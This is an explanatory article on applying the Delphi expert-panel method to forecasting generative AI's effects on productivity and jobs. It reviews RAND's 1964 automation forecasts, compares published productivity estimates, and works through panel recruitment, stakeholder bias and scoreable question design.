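# The Delphi Method for Forecasting the Economic Effects of Generative AI

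## What the Delphi method is and why it is applied to generative AI

The Delphi method is a procedure for getting a forecast, or a considered judgement, from a panel of experts who never meet. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. A facilitator (the person or team running the study) summarises their answers and reasons, sends the summary back without names and asks everyone to answer again. Each cycle is called a round, and the rounds continue until the panel agrees well enough or its answers stop changing.

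RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for military questions, and its use has since spread to medicine, business and public policy. In *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues (2021) found 28,200 Google Scholar results for the term from the previous five years. Despite this growth, RAND calls the methodological guidance thin in its user manual for Delphi studies, and researchers use both traditional and modified forms of the method.

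Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, is a recent subject for Delphi panels. Researchers use panels mainly because it is hard to predict from data how much faster productivity will grow, which jobs will change or disappear, and who will gain.

### Four features and what they are for

Most definitions of the Delphi method start with anonymity, which means that panellists do not learn who gave which answer. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* notes that in face-to-face discussions strong personalities dominate and groupthink sets in (people agree because the group seems to agree). Anonymity is meant to prevent this. It matters in practice for AI panels, where a Nobel laureate or the chief scientist of a leading laboratory would carry weight whatever the quality of the argument. *Responsible artificial intelligence in public health*, a 2025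 Delphi study, says that anonymity gives every expert equal weight. Anonymity usually holds only among the panellists, because the facilitator often has to know who answered, if only to send the next questionnaire.

Repeated rounds let experts change their minds. A single questionnaire records what an expert thought at one time, perhaps without having considered the question before. A second round lets the same expert correct a mistake or take account of an argument, and because the answers are anonymous, experts can revise them without embarrassment.

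Between rounds, the panellists receive controlled feedback, which is the facilitator's summary of the group's answers and reasons. It is "controlled" in that the facilitator removes names, repetition and irrelevant material, so that an economist who knows little about software can learn from an engineer's reasons without sitting through a debate. This also gives the facilitator considerable power, because a summary that omits an awkward dissenting reason will steer the next round, and the panel has no way of noticing the omission.

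The last feature is a statistical summary of the group's view. The facilitator calculates it from everyone's final answers and nobody has to sign a joint statement, so minority views still count and any remaining disagreement stays visible.

A Delphi study usually summarises the panel's answers with the median and the interquartile range. Suppose five panellists estimate how many percentage points generative AI will add to yearly productivity growth, and they answer 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 3.0. The median is the middle answer, 0.5. The interquartile range covers roughly the middle half of the answers, here 0.3 to 0.8, though statistical programs place the ends slightly differently. The mean is 0.94, higher than four of the five answers, because the 3.0 raises it. If that panellist had answered 6.0, the mean would have risen to 1.54, but the median and the interquartile range would have stayed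 the same.

Because the median resists extreme answers, it can hide a useful one. The panellist who said 3.0 may have seen something that the others missed. Facilitators therefore often ask panellists outside the interquartile range to explain their answers, and share the explanations with the rest of the panel. The interquartile range is not a margin of error, because it measures disagreement among the panellists rather than their distance from the truth. Five experts who have all read the same bank's report might give the same wrong answer.

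Not every study called a Delphi fully has all four features. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a two-round Policy Delphi on European AI governance with 29 experts in 2024. A Policy Delphi is used to map disagreement over policy options, while the classic form is used to produce a forecast or a consensus. They gave the panel only general findings from the first round and let new people join for the second, so only 12 of the 19 second-round respondents had taken part before. This design is defensible for collecting a wide range of views, but it cannot show whether feedback changed anybody's mind, because the panellists did not revisit their earlier answers.

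### Why past trends are a poor guide

A forecast of generative AI's economic effects depends on at least three other forecasts: how capable the systems will become, how fast firms will adopt them, and how the rest of the economy will respond. An error in any of these affects the overall forecast.

Expert forecasts of AI capability can shift quickly and depend heavily on how a question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares successive surveys of AI researchers. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, though a casual reader might take the two targets for the same thing. Both dates are now outdated, and other methods reviewed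 in the report give central estimates in the 2030s.

AI adoption happens at its own pace. The obvious way to estimate that pace is by historical analogy, but the answer depends on the analogy chosen. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarizes two estimates by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it resembles the spread of electricity in 1920s Europe, and about 0.8 if it resembles the American digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Electricity also took about 30 years to show up in productivity, so a ten-year forecast could be right about the size of AI's effect but wrong about its timing.

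The effects also depend on how the economy responds. A firm that drafts contracts in half the time may cut its prices, take on more clients or dismiss staff. Cheaper legal work lowers costs for other firms, which adds to the total gain. An effect that economists associate with William Baumol limits that gain. If AI raises productivity a lot in law but little in nursing or haircutting, the slow sectors come to make up a larger share of spending and hold down average productivity growth.

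### What the models give

Economists have still made estimates, most of them based on tasks. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) starts from Hulten's theorem, which implies that, as long as AI works by making particular tasks cheaper, the economy-wide gain equals the share of tasks it affects multiplied by the average cost saving on them.

Acemoglu's calculation of the best-known figure starts with the share of tasks in the United States that are exposed to AI, about 20%. Exposure means that the technology could perform or assist with a task, and is not a forecast of job losses. Acemoglu assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of the exposed tasks within ten years, which is 4.6% of all tasks (0.20 × 0.23). Labour costs on these tasks fall by 27% on average, and since labour makes up a little over half of total costs, the overall saving on them is about 15%.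 Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives roughly 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu meant this as an upper bound. Some tasks are harder for AI to learn because success depends on context and has no objective measure, and accounting for them lowered his ten-year estimate to below 0.53%. In June 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported Acemoglu's estimate as roughly 0.55%, barely changed after two years of new models.

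Other estimates are far higher. The table compares Acemoglu's ceiling with figures from the bank Goldman Sachs, the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group at the University of Pennsylvania), and Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The Goldman Sachs and Penn Wharton figures come from Cunningham's compilation.

| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Size |
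|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | US labour productivity growth, over ten years following widespread adoption | just under 1.5 points a year |
| Acemoglu | April 2024 (draft) | US total factor productivity growth over ten years | at most 0.07 points a year |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 2025 | Labour productivity growth over ten years in highly exposed G7 countries, such as the US and UK | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year |
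| Penn Wharton | September 2025 | US productivity and GDP by 2035 | 1.5% higher in total, about 0.15 points a year |

An extra 0.07 points of growth a year leaves productivity about 0.7% higher after a decade, while an extra 1.3 points leaves it roughly 14% higher. But the rows measure different things, which people tend to forget when they quote them side by side. Labour productivity is output per hour of work, and it also rises when firms buy more equipment for each worker. Total factor productivity is the part of growth that remains after counting extra labour and capital, so it is normally the smaller number. The OECD's *Miracle or myth* (2024) gave one projection for the United States in both forms, as 0.25 to 0.6 points a year of total factor productivity growth or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth.

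Comparing like with like narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimate the US gain in total factor productivity at around 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year, still four to ten times Acemoglu's upper bound.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the inputs. Aghion and Bunel also applied Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence for each component and got a median of 0.68 points a year instead of 0.07. The OECD economists' range covers slow to fast adoption. At the high end, the research group Epoch AI published a model in March 2025 that gives 30% annual growth in world output by 2035 under its default settings. Ege Erdil, its lead author, corrected this by judgement, saying that he did not personally expect such growth in the United States within ten years.

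The best argument for a panel is that the models already depend on somebody's judgement for numbers such as the share of exposed tasks that firms will automate by 2035. A Delphi study can ask many people for these estimates and record their reasons. Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth (2026), who ran a Delphi study on AI and skills for the British government, call such a fast-moving and uncertain field an ideal candidate for the method. *Voice-Controlled Intelligent Personal Assistants in Health Care*, an earlier Delphi study, argues more generally that human judgement is needed where historical or technical data are missing.

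Missing data also weaken this argument, because they leave the experts with little to learn from. Sarma and colleagues point out that few AI forecasts have been resolved, which makes it hard to check anyone's record. They add that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Controlled feedback works best when panellists disagree because some of them lack a fact. If they have the same facts but weigh them differently, they may learn only what the majority thinks from another round.

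### A recommended procedure, and a verdict on it

Costa, Aparicio and Aparicio (2024), in *Socio-Economic Consequences of Generative AI*, review eight methods for predicting the effects of generative AI, from econometric models to agent-based simulation (computer models in which many simple actors interact). For Delphi they recommend a diverse panel drawn from economics and from AI, and a sequence of steps:

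1. Define the scope of the study.
2. Write open-ended questions, for instance on productivity or labour markets.
3. Aggregate the responses.
4. Refine the questions in the light of what came back.
5. Repeat the survey until the panel reaches consensus or stability.

Consensus here means that panellists agree within a round, and stability means that their answers change little from one round to the next. A panel can be stable even when it is evenly divided. Starting with open questions is useful for a technology as new as generative AI, because a facilitator who starts with fixed options can learn only about effects they have already thought of.

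They credit Delphi with gathering expert opinion in a structured way and converging on a range of impacts, but they consider it subjective, prone to expert bias and poorly suited to specific predictions. They rate its robustness, meaning how well results hold up when assumptions change, as low to moderate. They give scenario analysis, the practice of writing out several possible futures, the same ratings as Delphi on all four of their criteria.

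This is limited evidence as it stands. Costa and colleagues review methods but run no Delphi panel, and the three works they cite for Delphi's strengths and weaknesses date from 1963, 1975 and 1999. Their scale is also hard to interpret. A "high" score for uncertainty is supposed to mean that a method copes well with unpredictable conditions, yet they attribute Delphi's high score to the subjectivity of expert judgement, which sounds like a weakness.

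The three complaints also differ in strength. Subjectivity barely distinguishes Delphi from its rivals, because the task-based models also rely heavily on judgement. Expert bias is more serious, because a panel of AI developers and a panel of labour economists might each reach a consensus on different numbers, and anonymity doesn't correct for who was invited. The complaint about specific predictions can be tested by comparing panels' forecasts with what happened, and with the plain average of forecasts from experts who never saw one another's answers.

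Researchers have run a fair number of Delphi studies on AI, and *The future of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Ilan Alon and three co-authors, reviews recent ones. Park, Sernova and Park (2026), in *Strategic equity compensation*, summarise the review as covering AI ethics, the effect of automation on employment, and data governance, so researchers have already applied the method to the labour market. Ojanen and colleagues cite the review when they note that very few Delphi studies, if any, examine specific mechanisms for governing AI, and that most published work deals with single sectors such as health care, education or manufacturing. Sector panels have the advantage of drawing on people who know the work in detail. But combining their results into a national productivity figure would require the same assumptions about adoption and knock-on effects that economists disagree about.

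## RAND's first panels and their forecasts about automation

For RAND's first Delphi panel, in the early 1950s, researchers Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their anonymous first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After further questionnaires, the range narrowed to 167 to 360.

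The highest answer was 100 times the lowest at the start and about twice the lowest at the end. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the method as a way to obtain the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. But the experiment could only measure agreement, because the attack never happened and nobody learned the true number. The panel was also very small, with only seven people.

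Helmer's later study with T. J. Gordon, a consultant to RAND, is easier to check because its panels predicted dates for events. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), they ran six concurrent panels on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The six panels included 20 engineers and 17 physical scientists but only 12 economists. The science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke also took part.

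### How suggestions became dates

Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first, Gordon and Helmer asked open questions about what might happen in the next 50 years. They sorted the suggestions into a list, which had 49 items for the science panel.

In the second round, panellists estimated when each event would happen by dividing 100 percentage points among a series of periods, the last of which was "never". Gordon and Helmer used these figures to find the year by which each panellist thought the event had an even chance of happening. Someone who put 20 points on the years before 1972, 30 on 1972 to 1978 and the rest on later periods would have had an even-chance date of 1978. Gordon and Helmer then took the median and quartiles of these dates across the panel. For reliable weather forecasts, the median date was 1975, with a quarter of the panel giving dates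 before 1972 and a quarter giving dates after 1988.

Gordon and Helmer considered that close enough to call a consensus. In the third round, they announced the items the panel agreed on and invited objections. They selected some of the remaining items, reworded a few, and asked for new dates. Anyone whose date fell outside a stated period had to explain why. In the fourth round, the panel saw the majority's view beside the minority's reasons and answered again. On the automated interpretation of medical symptoms, for example, the minority argued that someone would have to keep revising the diagnostic rules because bacteria and viruses adapt.

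*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) later made it standard to ask panelists for their reasons when their answers fell outside the interquartile range. In the looser 1964 procedure, Gordon and Helmer judged for themselves when a consensus was good enough and which disputed items deserved another round, whereas a modern facilitator would be expected to set a stopping rule in advance. Gordon and Helmer afterwards wondered whether the population panel would have stayed so optimistic if it had spent another round or two examining its reasons.

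One of the automation panel's questions shows how much wording could matter. In the second round, the question was about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and the upper quartile of the answers was "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced it with one about a machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was then 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round, they added that "understands" meant only that the machine could answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

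By the end, the panellists were estimating the date of a different and much more modest event, and some of the early disagreement had probably been about what the question meant, so their agreement can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Gordon and Helmer said as much, and added that they could find no general pattern of rewording improving agreement.

### What the automation panel expected

The panel's final list had 25 events. The fifth, in order of median date, was the automation of office work and services "leading to displacement" of 25% of the current work force. Its position implies a median date between 1974 and 1979, 10 to 15 years after the forecast.

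The panel also discussed unemployment, which almost every panellist called a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, while the majority thought suitable measures would prevent severe disruption. The panellists proposed ten such measures and rated each for effectiveness, desirability and likelihood. Retraining and new types of employment rated near the top. The panellists considered a 20% cut in the working week minor to moderate in effectiveness but fairly likely to happen, and they rated laws to protect household and service jobs from automation lowest on all three counts.

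The three sets of ratings were highly correlated. Some correlation makes sense, since people tend to want policies that work and governments may be readier to adopt them. But panellists may also have thought policies were more likely to happen because they liked them. The majority's confidence that society would cope depended on those policies, so its forecast may have been partly wishful. Gordon and Helmer were gloomier in their own commentary, warning that large parts of the population might be left without suitable work and that earning a living might become a privilege.

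At least one participant rejected the premise, writing in an anonymous comment in the appendix that "there is no relation between level of technology and level of employment" and that technological change was no faster than it had been over the previous 100 years.

### The forecasts against events

The table sets five of the automation panel's forecasts beside what had happened by the median date.

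| Event | Median date | Outcome by then |
|---|---|---|
| Automated looking up of legal information | 1974–1979 | Lawyers could search case law by computer |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Translation programs existed, but people had to correct their output |
| Office automation displaces 25% of the work force | 1974–1979 | No displacement on this scale |
| Machine scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | No computer could read and answer such a test |
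| International agreements guarantee the world's population an economic minimum, thanks to automation | 2024 | No such agreements |

A median date is the year by which half the panel gave the event at least an even chance of happening, so even if a panel is good, many of its events should happen after their median dates. Scoring the forecasts fairly would require the whole list and a rule for deciding when each event had happened. No such rule would work for some items, including the one about education "becoming a respectable leisure pastime".

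The translation and IQ forecasts were wrong about the technology. Programmers needed decades longer than the panel expected to get computers to handle ordinary language. Computers did enter offices in large numbers, but their effect on jobs was far smaller than the office forecast predicted.

Many more Americans had jobs in 1979 than in 1964, so employment did not collapse. This does not strictly refute the forecast, however, because displacement means losing a particular job, and total employment can still rise if enough new jobs appear elsewhere. The panel did not make clear whether a typist who moved to another position counted as displaced.

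Still, economists would probably have noticed if office machines had taken a quarter of the work force's jobs, and in the 1980s they were still discussing such a loss as a possibility. *The future of work* (Levitan and Johnson, 1982), an article in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review*, described futurists who saw a sweeping technological revolution just beginning. Levitan and Johnson themselves expected "no revolutionary loss of employment". They pointed out that computerised automation had been feasible in theory for more than a decade, but was held back by constraints such as the need for investment.

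Allowing for the panel's uncertainty doesn't make the forecast right either. Gordon and Helmer also asked panellists for the year by which they were 90% confident that an event would have happened. On average, this was 1.8 times as far ahead as the even-chance date. If the office forecast followed that pattern, its 90% date fell between 1982 and 1991.

Part of the trouble was that the question joined a technical development to an economic effect and asked for a single date. A panellist could be right about computers in offices and wrong about jobs, and the answer would not show which part was wrong. A later Delphi study, *A Two-Factor Model of the Effects of Office Automation on Employment* (Porter, 1987), separated the two. Its panel considered both how much labour new technology would save on a given amount of office work and how much the amount of work would grow. If each task takes 30%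 less labour, but cheap copying and record-keeping lead firms to do 40% more tasks, total labour falls by only 2% (0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98).

Porter's panel predicted modest declines in office work, a much smaller effect than the 1964 panel had expected, even though computers had improved greatly since.

Gordon and Helmer had already split a question in a similar way with their weapons panel. They asked for conditional forecasts, which assume that a stated scenario comes true: when each weapon would be ready if policy stayed the same, and when under a crash programme. They then asked for an unconditional date, which required panellists to guess whether a crash programme would happen. The unconditional forecasts were about 30% less precise than those that assumed no change in policy, measured by the width of the interquartile range. The automation panel would also have benefited from conditional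 questions, such as one about jobs that assumed a fixed share of offices using computers.

### How much the agreement was worth

Across the four panels where Gordon and Helmer could compare repeated questions, the final interquartile range was typically five-eighths as wide as the original. The automation panel converged least, to about 73% of the original width. Forecasts still varied widely on some questions. The automation panel's median forecast for when people would extend their intelligence by connecting their brains directly to computers was 2010, with quartiles of 1985 and 2600. The science panel's median for the same event was 2020, and its upper quartile was "never".

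The panels' membership changed from round to round. The automation panel returned 10 questionnaires in the first round, 10 in the second, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth. The participation figures imply that 26 people took part, of whom only four answered all four questionnaires and 11 answered just one. At least nine of the 19 people in the last round had not answered the first. The range of forecasts may therefore have narrowed because the feedback changed panellists' minds, or simply because different people were answering.

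Panelists could also change their forecasts in response to the news. The war prevention panel gave a lower chance of a major war in January 1964 than it had in June 1963. This time Gordon and Helmer compared the answers of the people who had responded on both dates. None had raised their estimate of the chance of war within ten years, and the typical reduction was a fifth of the original figure. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to events during those seven months. Turnover can't explain a change in the same people's answers, but separating the effect of feedback from that of the news would have required a comparison group that received no feedback.

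Gordon and Helmer acknowledged most of these problems. They regretted the turnover and the two-month gaps, and conceded that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous. They had sometimes asked for the exact date of a gradual change, as in the office question. One participant had complained of "a multitude of incompetent guessers", and Gordon and Helmer admitted that less informed panellists had diluted the answers of the real experts. They suggested that panellists should rate their own competence on each question.

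They partly accepted the complaint that medians exclude the unusual forecaster who turns out to be right. They argued that a panel in principle rejects an outlying opinion only after hearing the reasons for it, but in practice they had not pressed hard enough for those reasons or given the panel enough chance to criticise them. This matters for the office forecast because the participant who saw no link between technology and employment had raised an objection the panel needed to answer.

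Another objection was that a forecast can change what it predicts. A published warning about mass unemployment might lead a government to pay for retraining, which would make the warning less likely to come true. One panellist thought this made some forecasts circular. Gordon and Helmer answered that a forecast is consistent if f(x) = x, where x is the probability the forecaster announces and f(x) is the probability of the event after the announcement. Suppose a crisis has a 60% chance of happening if nobody says anything, and warnings reduce the risk according to f(x) = 0.6 − 0.5x. Announcing 60% would lower the chance to 30%, making the forecast wrong, but announcing 40% would lower it to 40%, as forecast.

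The economist Herbert Simon had published a similar argument about election forecasts in 1954. The argument rebuts the charge of circularity, though in practice nobody knows the function f. Gordon and Helmer accepted that a panellist might still slant an answer to influence policy, and anonymity would protect that panellist as well as the honest ones.

The 1964 study showed that a facilitator could question busy experts by post, turn their loose suggestions into dated forecasts, and usually bring them to moderate agreement without a meeting. Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the forecasts were reliable. They thought explicit, reasoned opinions were a better basis for planning than unexamined ones, which is plausible. But no second group of experts forecast the same events by another method, so the study could not show whether the panels did better than the average of independent forecasts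 or a single well-chosen expert.

They also left open whether panellists had changed their answers for good reasons or because of social pressure, and listed this as a subject for further research. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) extended the study of group opinion through a long series of experiments. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a later defence of long-range forecasting, proposed instead to judge forecasts by whether they help separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. Gordon and Helmer's revised IQ question passes that test reasonably well, since much of the first disagreement was over wording. The office question fails because its single date hid the most important uncertainty, which was how firms and workers would act once the machines arrived.

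## Choosing the panel and writing the questions

Many of the faults in Gordon and Helmer's study came from its preparation. People joined and left the panels between rounds, and some questions combined a technology with its economic effects. The example below follows a facilitator who tries to avoid these faults. The facilitator, panellists, answers and comments are invented, but the advice comes from published guides to the method.

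Twenty people will forecast how fast US labour productivity (output per hour worked) will grow on average from 2027 to 2036. Eight are growth economists or macroeconomists, four are labour economists, four are AI researchers and four manage the adoption of AI in firms. The AI researchers know most about what the systems can do, and the managers know how long firms take to get any use out of them. Labour economists study how jobs and hours respond, and macroeconomists study how gains in individual industries add up across the economy.

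### Finding twenty people

Recruitment starts with a sampling frame, the list of people whom the facilitator could invite. Okoli and Pawlowski (2004), in *The Delphi Method as a Research Tool*, advise listing the relevant disciplines, organisations and publications before any names. A facilitator who starts with names will think of acquaintances and may overlook a whole class of expert. The research team then fills these categories with names from journals, membership lists and its own contacts, and asks those people to nominate others. In their worked example, a proposed study of e-commerce in Sub-Saharan Africa, Okoli and Pawlowski expected to collect about 200 names. Each team member would rank the candidates alone, then the team would reconcile the rankings and invite people from the top until the panel was full.

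Economists are easy to find because they publish. The facilitator can invite those who have recently published on growth and employment, and add forecasters from central banks and private companies. AI researchers publish too, though some can't discuss their employers' unreleased work. The people who introduce AI into insurers and warehouses can't be found through journals, so the facilitator has to go through trade associations and employers, and will mostly hear of managers whose projects went well. Nominations fill some of the gaps, but people tend to nominate colleagues who think as they do. Okoli and Pawlowski record who nominated whom to help with follow-up, and the facilitator can use the same record to limit how many panelists any one person nominates.

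*The Delphi Method for Graduate Research* gives four criteria for a panellist: knowledge and experience, willingness to take part, enough time, and communication skills. Communication skills matter because panellists can persuade each other only in writing. The knowledge required differs by group. An economist needs to have done recent work on productivity or employment, and an AI researcher must have built or tested current systems. A manager must have run an AI project for at least a year in a firm that measured the results, since someone who has only bought the licences knows little about AI's effect on output. Meeting these criteria doesn't show that a person can forecast. If a candidate has published predictions with dates attached, the facilitator should check how accurate they were, but most candidates will have no such record.

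Okoli and Pawlowski recommend 10 to 18 people per panel, a range they take from earlier literature and justify by how groups reach consensus, not by statistical power. Rowe and Wright, in their 2001 principles for using Delphi in forecasting, recommend 5 to 20 experts with relevant and varied knowledge. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, questioned panels of six senior experts on endurance and strength training and found that new themes stopped appearing before the sixth expert. This is useful evidence of how many people it takes to collect the arguments in a field, but it does not show how well six people would forecast a decade of productivity growth.

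Adding people improves a forecast less than one might expect, because experts often make the same mistakes. Suppose each panellist's error has a standard deviation of σ and any two panellists' errors have a correlation of ρ. If the errors average zero, the average of n forecasts has an error with variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

A larger panel shrinks only the (1 − ρ)/n term. If each panelist's typical error (σ) is one percentage point and the correlation between panelists' errors (ρ) is 0.5, the typical error of the panel's average forecast is 0.72 points with 20 people and 0.71 with 200. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces the 20-person panel's error to 0.49 points.

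Mixing expertise can lower ρ. Twenty macroeconomists who reason from the slow spread of electricity may all forecast too low, whereas an AI researcher who is wrong will probably be wrong for another reason. Nobody knows ρ for such a panel, and the calculation assumes that the newcomers are as well informed as the people they replace. If they aren't, σ rises, which was the problem with the "incompetent guessers" of 1964.

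Okoli and Pawlowski would pool these 20 people for the opening questionnaire, because mixed groups have more ideas. They would then split them into panels by profession, because people with similar backgrounds agree more easily and the facilitator can compare the panels. This makes sense for ranking a list of priorities. In a forecast, however, agreement that comes from choosing similar people is little evidence that the forecast is accurate, and separate panels would keep the macroeconomists from reading what the managers know about adoption.

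Speed and Metwally warn, however, that mixed panels can drift towards whatever everybody will accept and sideline minority insights. Because 12 of the 20 panellists are economists, the median will lean towards what economists think. The facilitator should therefore publish each group's answers next to the whole panel's at the end, without treating a group of four as representative of its profession.

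### Who accepts, and who has a stake

Many experts decline to join a panel. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) invited 32 people to a Delphi study on research priorities in AI forecasting, and 15 took part. At that rate, filling the 20 places on the productivity panel would take about 43 invitations, and the 23 people who decline may think differently from those who accept.

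Experts who expect a lot from AI may find the study more interesting and accept more often, which would raise the panel's average forecast. Suppose half of all eligible experts expect productivity to grow by 1.5% a year and the other half expect 3%, for an average of 2.25%. If 60% of those who expect 3% accept and only 20% of the others do, three quarters of the panel will expect 3% and its average will be about 2.6%. Feedback between rounds can't correct this, because the people who would have objected are absent. A quick way to check for this bias is to ask everyone who declines for a single growth forecast and compare those forecasts with the panel's first answers.

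People who work on AI seem to expect more of it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with the staff of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A detailed summary in Korean, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff answered mostly the same questions in August 2026.

| Measure | US adults | Anthropic staff |
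|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that they think AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| Think AI could take over four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% (workers) | over half |
| Report that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
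| US GDP growth in 2030 implied by their answers (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth rates in the last row by entering each respondent's answers about capabilities, adoption, autonomy, time savings and finding new work into Anthropic's economic model. The rates are therefore not the respondents' own forecasts. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap.

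Financial interest might explain some of the difference, since the staff gain if AI succeeds. People who already expected a lot from AI may also be more likely to apply for jobs at an AI company. Some of the gap in the questions about people's own work reflects differences between their jobs, because AI can take over more of a programmer's day than a nurse's. But the gap is still 52 percentage points on the Nobel question, which does not depend on the respondent's job.

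Experience is another possible cause. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues conclude from surveys that workers learn how far AI can replace their labour by using it, well before anyone loses a job. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the people who used Claude in the most automated way expected AI to take on more of their tasks, though high expectations may have led them to delegate more.

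The two surveys also differed in method. The adults came from an opt-in online panel, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the population. The staff poll was internal and unweighted. Only the adults could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. Counting them as people who did not expect a Nobel-level discovery would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%, widening the gap between the public and the staff.

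The staff may know more than the public, or they may have absorbed their employer's expectations, so none of this shows which group is right. Even the public's forecast is not cautious, because growth of 5.4% would be exceptional for the United States. The most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* has growth of 15% a year, which is lower than the staff's 17.1%, and some of the economists who reviewed the model thought that scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

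A facilitator should also ask separately about the size of AI's effects and whether people welcome them. Surveys by the Pew Research Center found AI experts far more optimistic than the American public, but someone could expect very fast growth and still dread it.

Excluding everyone with a stake would remove some of the people who know most about the technology. Economists have stakes too, since a high forecast would be awkward for anyone who has published a low estimate. The facilitator therefore asks all 20 panellists to declare their interests, accepts no more than one person per employer, and takes at least two of the four AI researchers from outside companies that sell AI. At the end, the facilitator recalculates the median without the panellists who have a financial interest. If the median barely changes, those interests probably had little effect on the result.

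In the Anthropic comparison, staff and members of the public who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both groups. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and less about how the labour market would respond. If experts disagree in the same way, questions that ask for forecasts assuming a given level of AI capability should remove some of their disagreement and make the rest easier to see.

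### A question that somebody can score

Nobody will be able to score answers to the natural question, "How much will AI add to productivity growth?", because nobody will observe what growth would have been without AI.

Anthropic's scenarios for 2030 illustrate the difficulty. In the modest one, US GDP is $34.10 trillion with AI and $33.56 trillion without it, a difference of 1.6% (Brown, 2026, *How AI might reshape the economy*). Government statisticians will eventually publish actual GDP for 2030, but the figure without AI comes from a model. If that figure were 1% higher, at about $33.9 trillion, AI's contribution would fall from 1.6% to 0.6%, and no published statistic could show which estimate was correct.

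The facilitator therefore asks about a number that an official body will publish:

> At what average annual rate will labour productivity in the US nonfarm business sector grow between 2026 and 2036? Use the compound rate between the annual averages for those two years in the Bureau of Labor Statistics data available on 1 October 2037. Please give your 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

Each detail in the question prevents a misunderstanding. "Growth for 2027 to 2036" could mean ten yearly increases starting with 2027, or the nine increases between the 2027 level and the 2036 level. The compound rate over the ten increases is (P₂₀₃₆/P₂₀₂₆)^(1/10) − 1, where P is the productivity index for each year. If the index rises from 100 to 120, the rate is 1.84% a year, but a panellist who divides 20% by ten will answer 2%. The question needs a cut-off date because the Bureau revises its figures. It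 also needs to name the sector, because a forecast for the whole economy would include government, where output is hard to measure.

The panellist thinks growth has a one-in-ten chance of falling below the 10th percentile and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the 90th. A single best guess would hide the difference between an economist who is nearly sure of 2% growth and one who thinks anything from 0.5% to 6% is possible.

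The facilitator can score percentiles with a lopsided penalty. Let τ be the level of the percentile (0.9 for the 90th), q the panellist's figure and y the published outcome. The penalty is τ(y − q) if the outcome is above the figure and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below. If a panellist gives 3% as the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.45 for an outcome of 3.5% and 0.05 for an outcome of 2.5%. Panellists minimise their expected penalty by giving the percentiles they believe.

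One outcome still can't show whether a person's ranges are generally too narrow. The facilitator also asks the same question about 2027 alone and 2028 alone, to be able to score some answers within a few years, although a recession or recovery can easily outweigh AI's effect in a single year.

Panellists then make conditional forecasts for three scenarios of AI progress. The facilitator describes a fixed set of office projects, each of which would take an experienced professional a month, and names an independent body to grade the results. In the slow scenario, AI systems working alone can complete fewer than a quarter of the projects to a professional standard by the end of 2030. In the middle scenario they can complete between a quarter and three quarters, and in the fast scenario more than three quarters. Panellists give the probability of each scenario and their three percentiles for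 productivity growth if it occurs.

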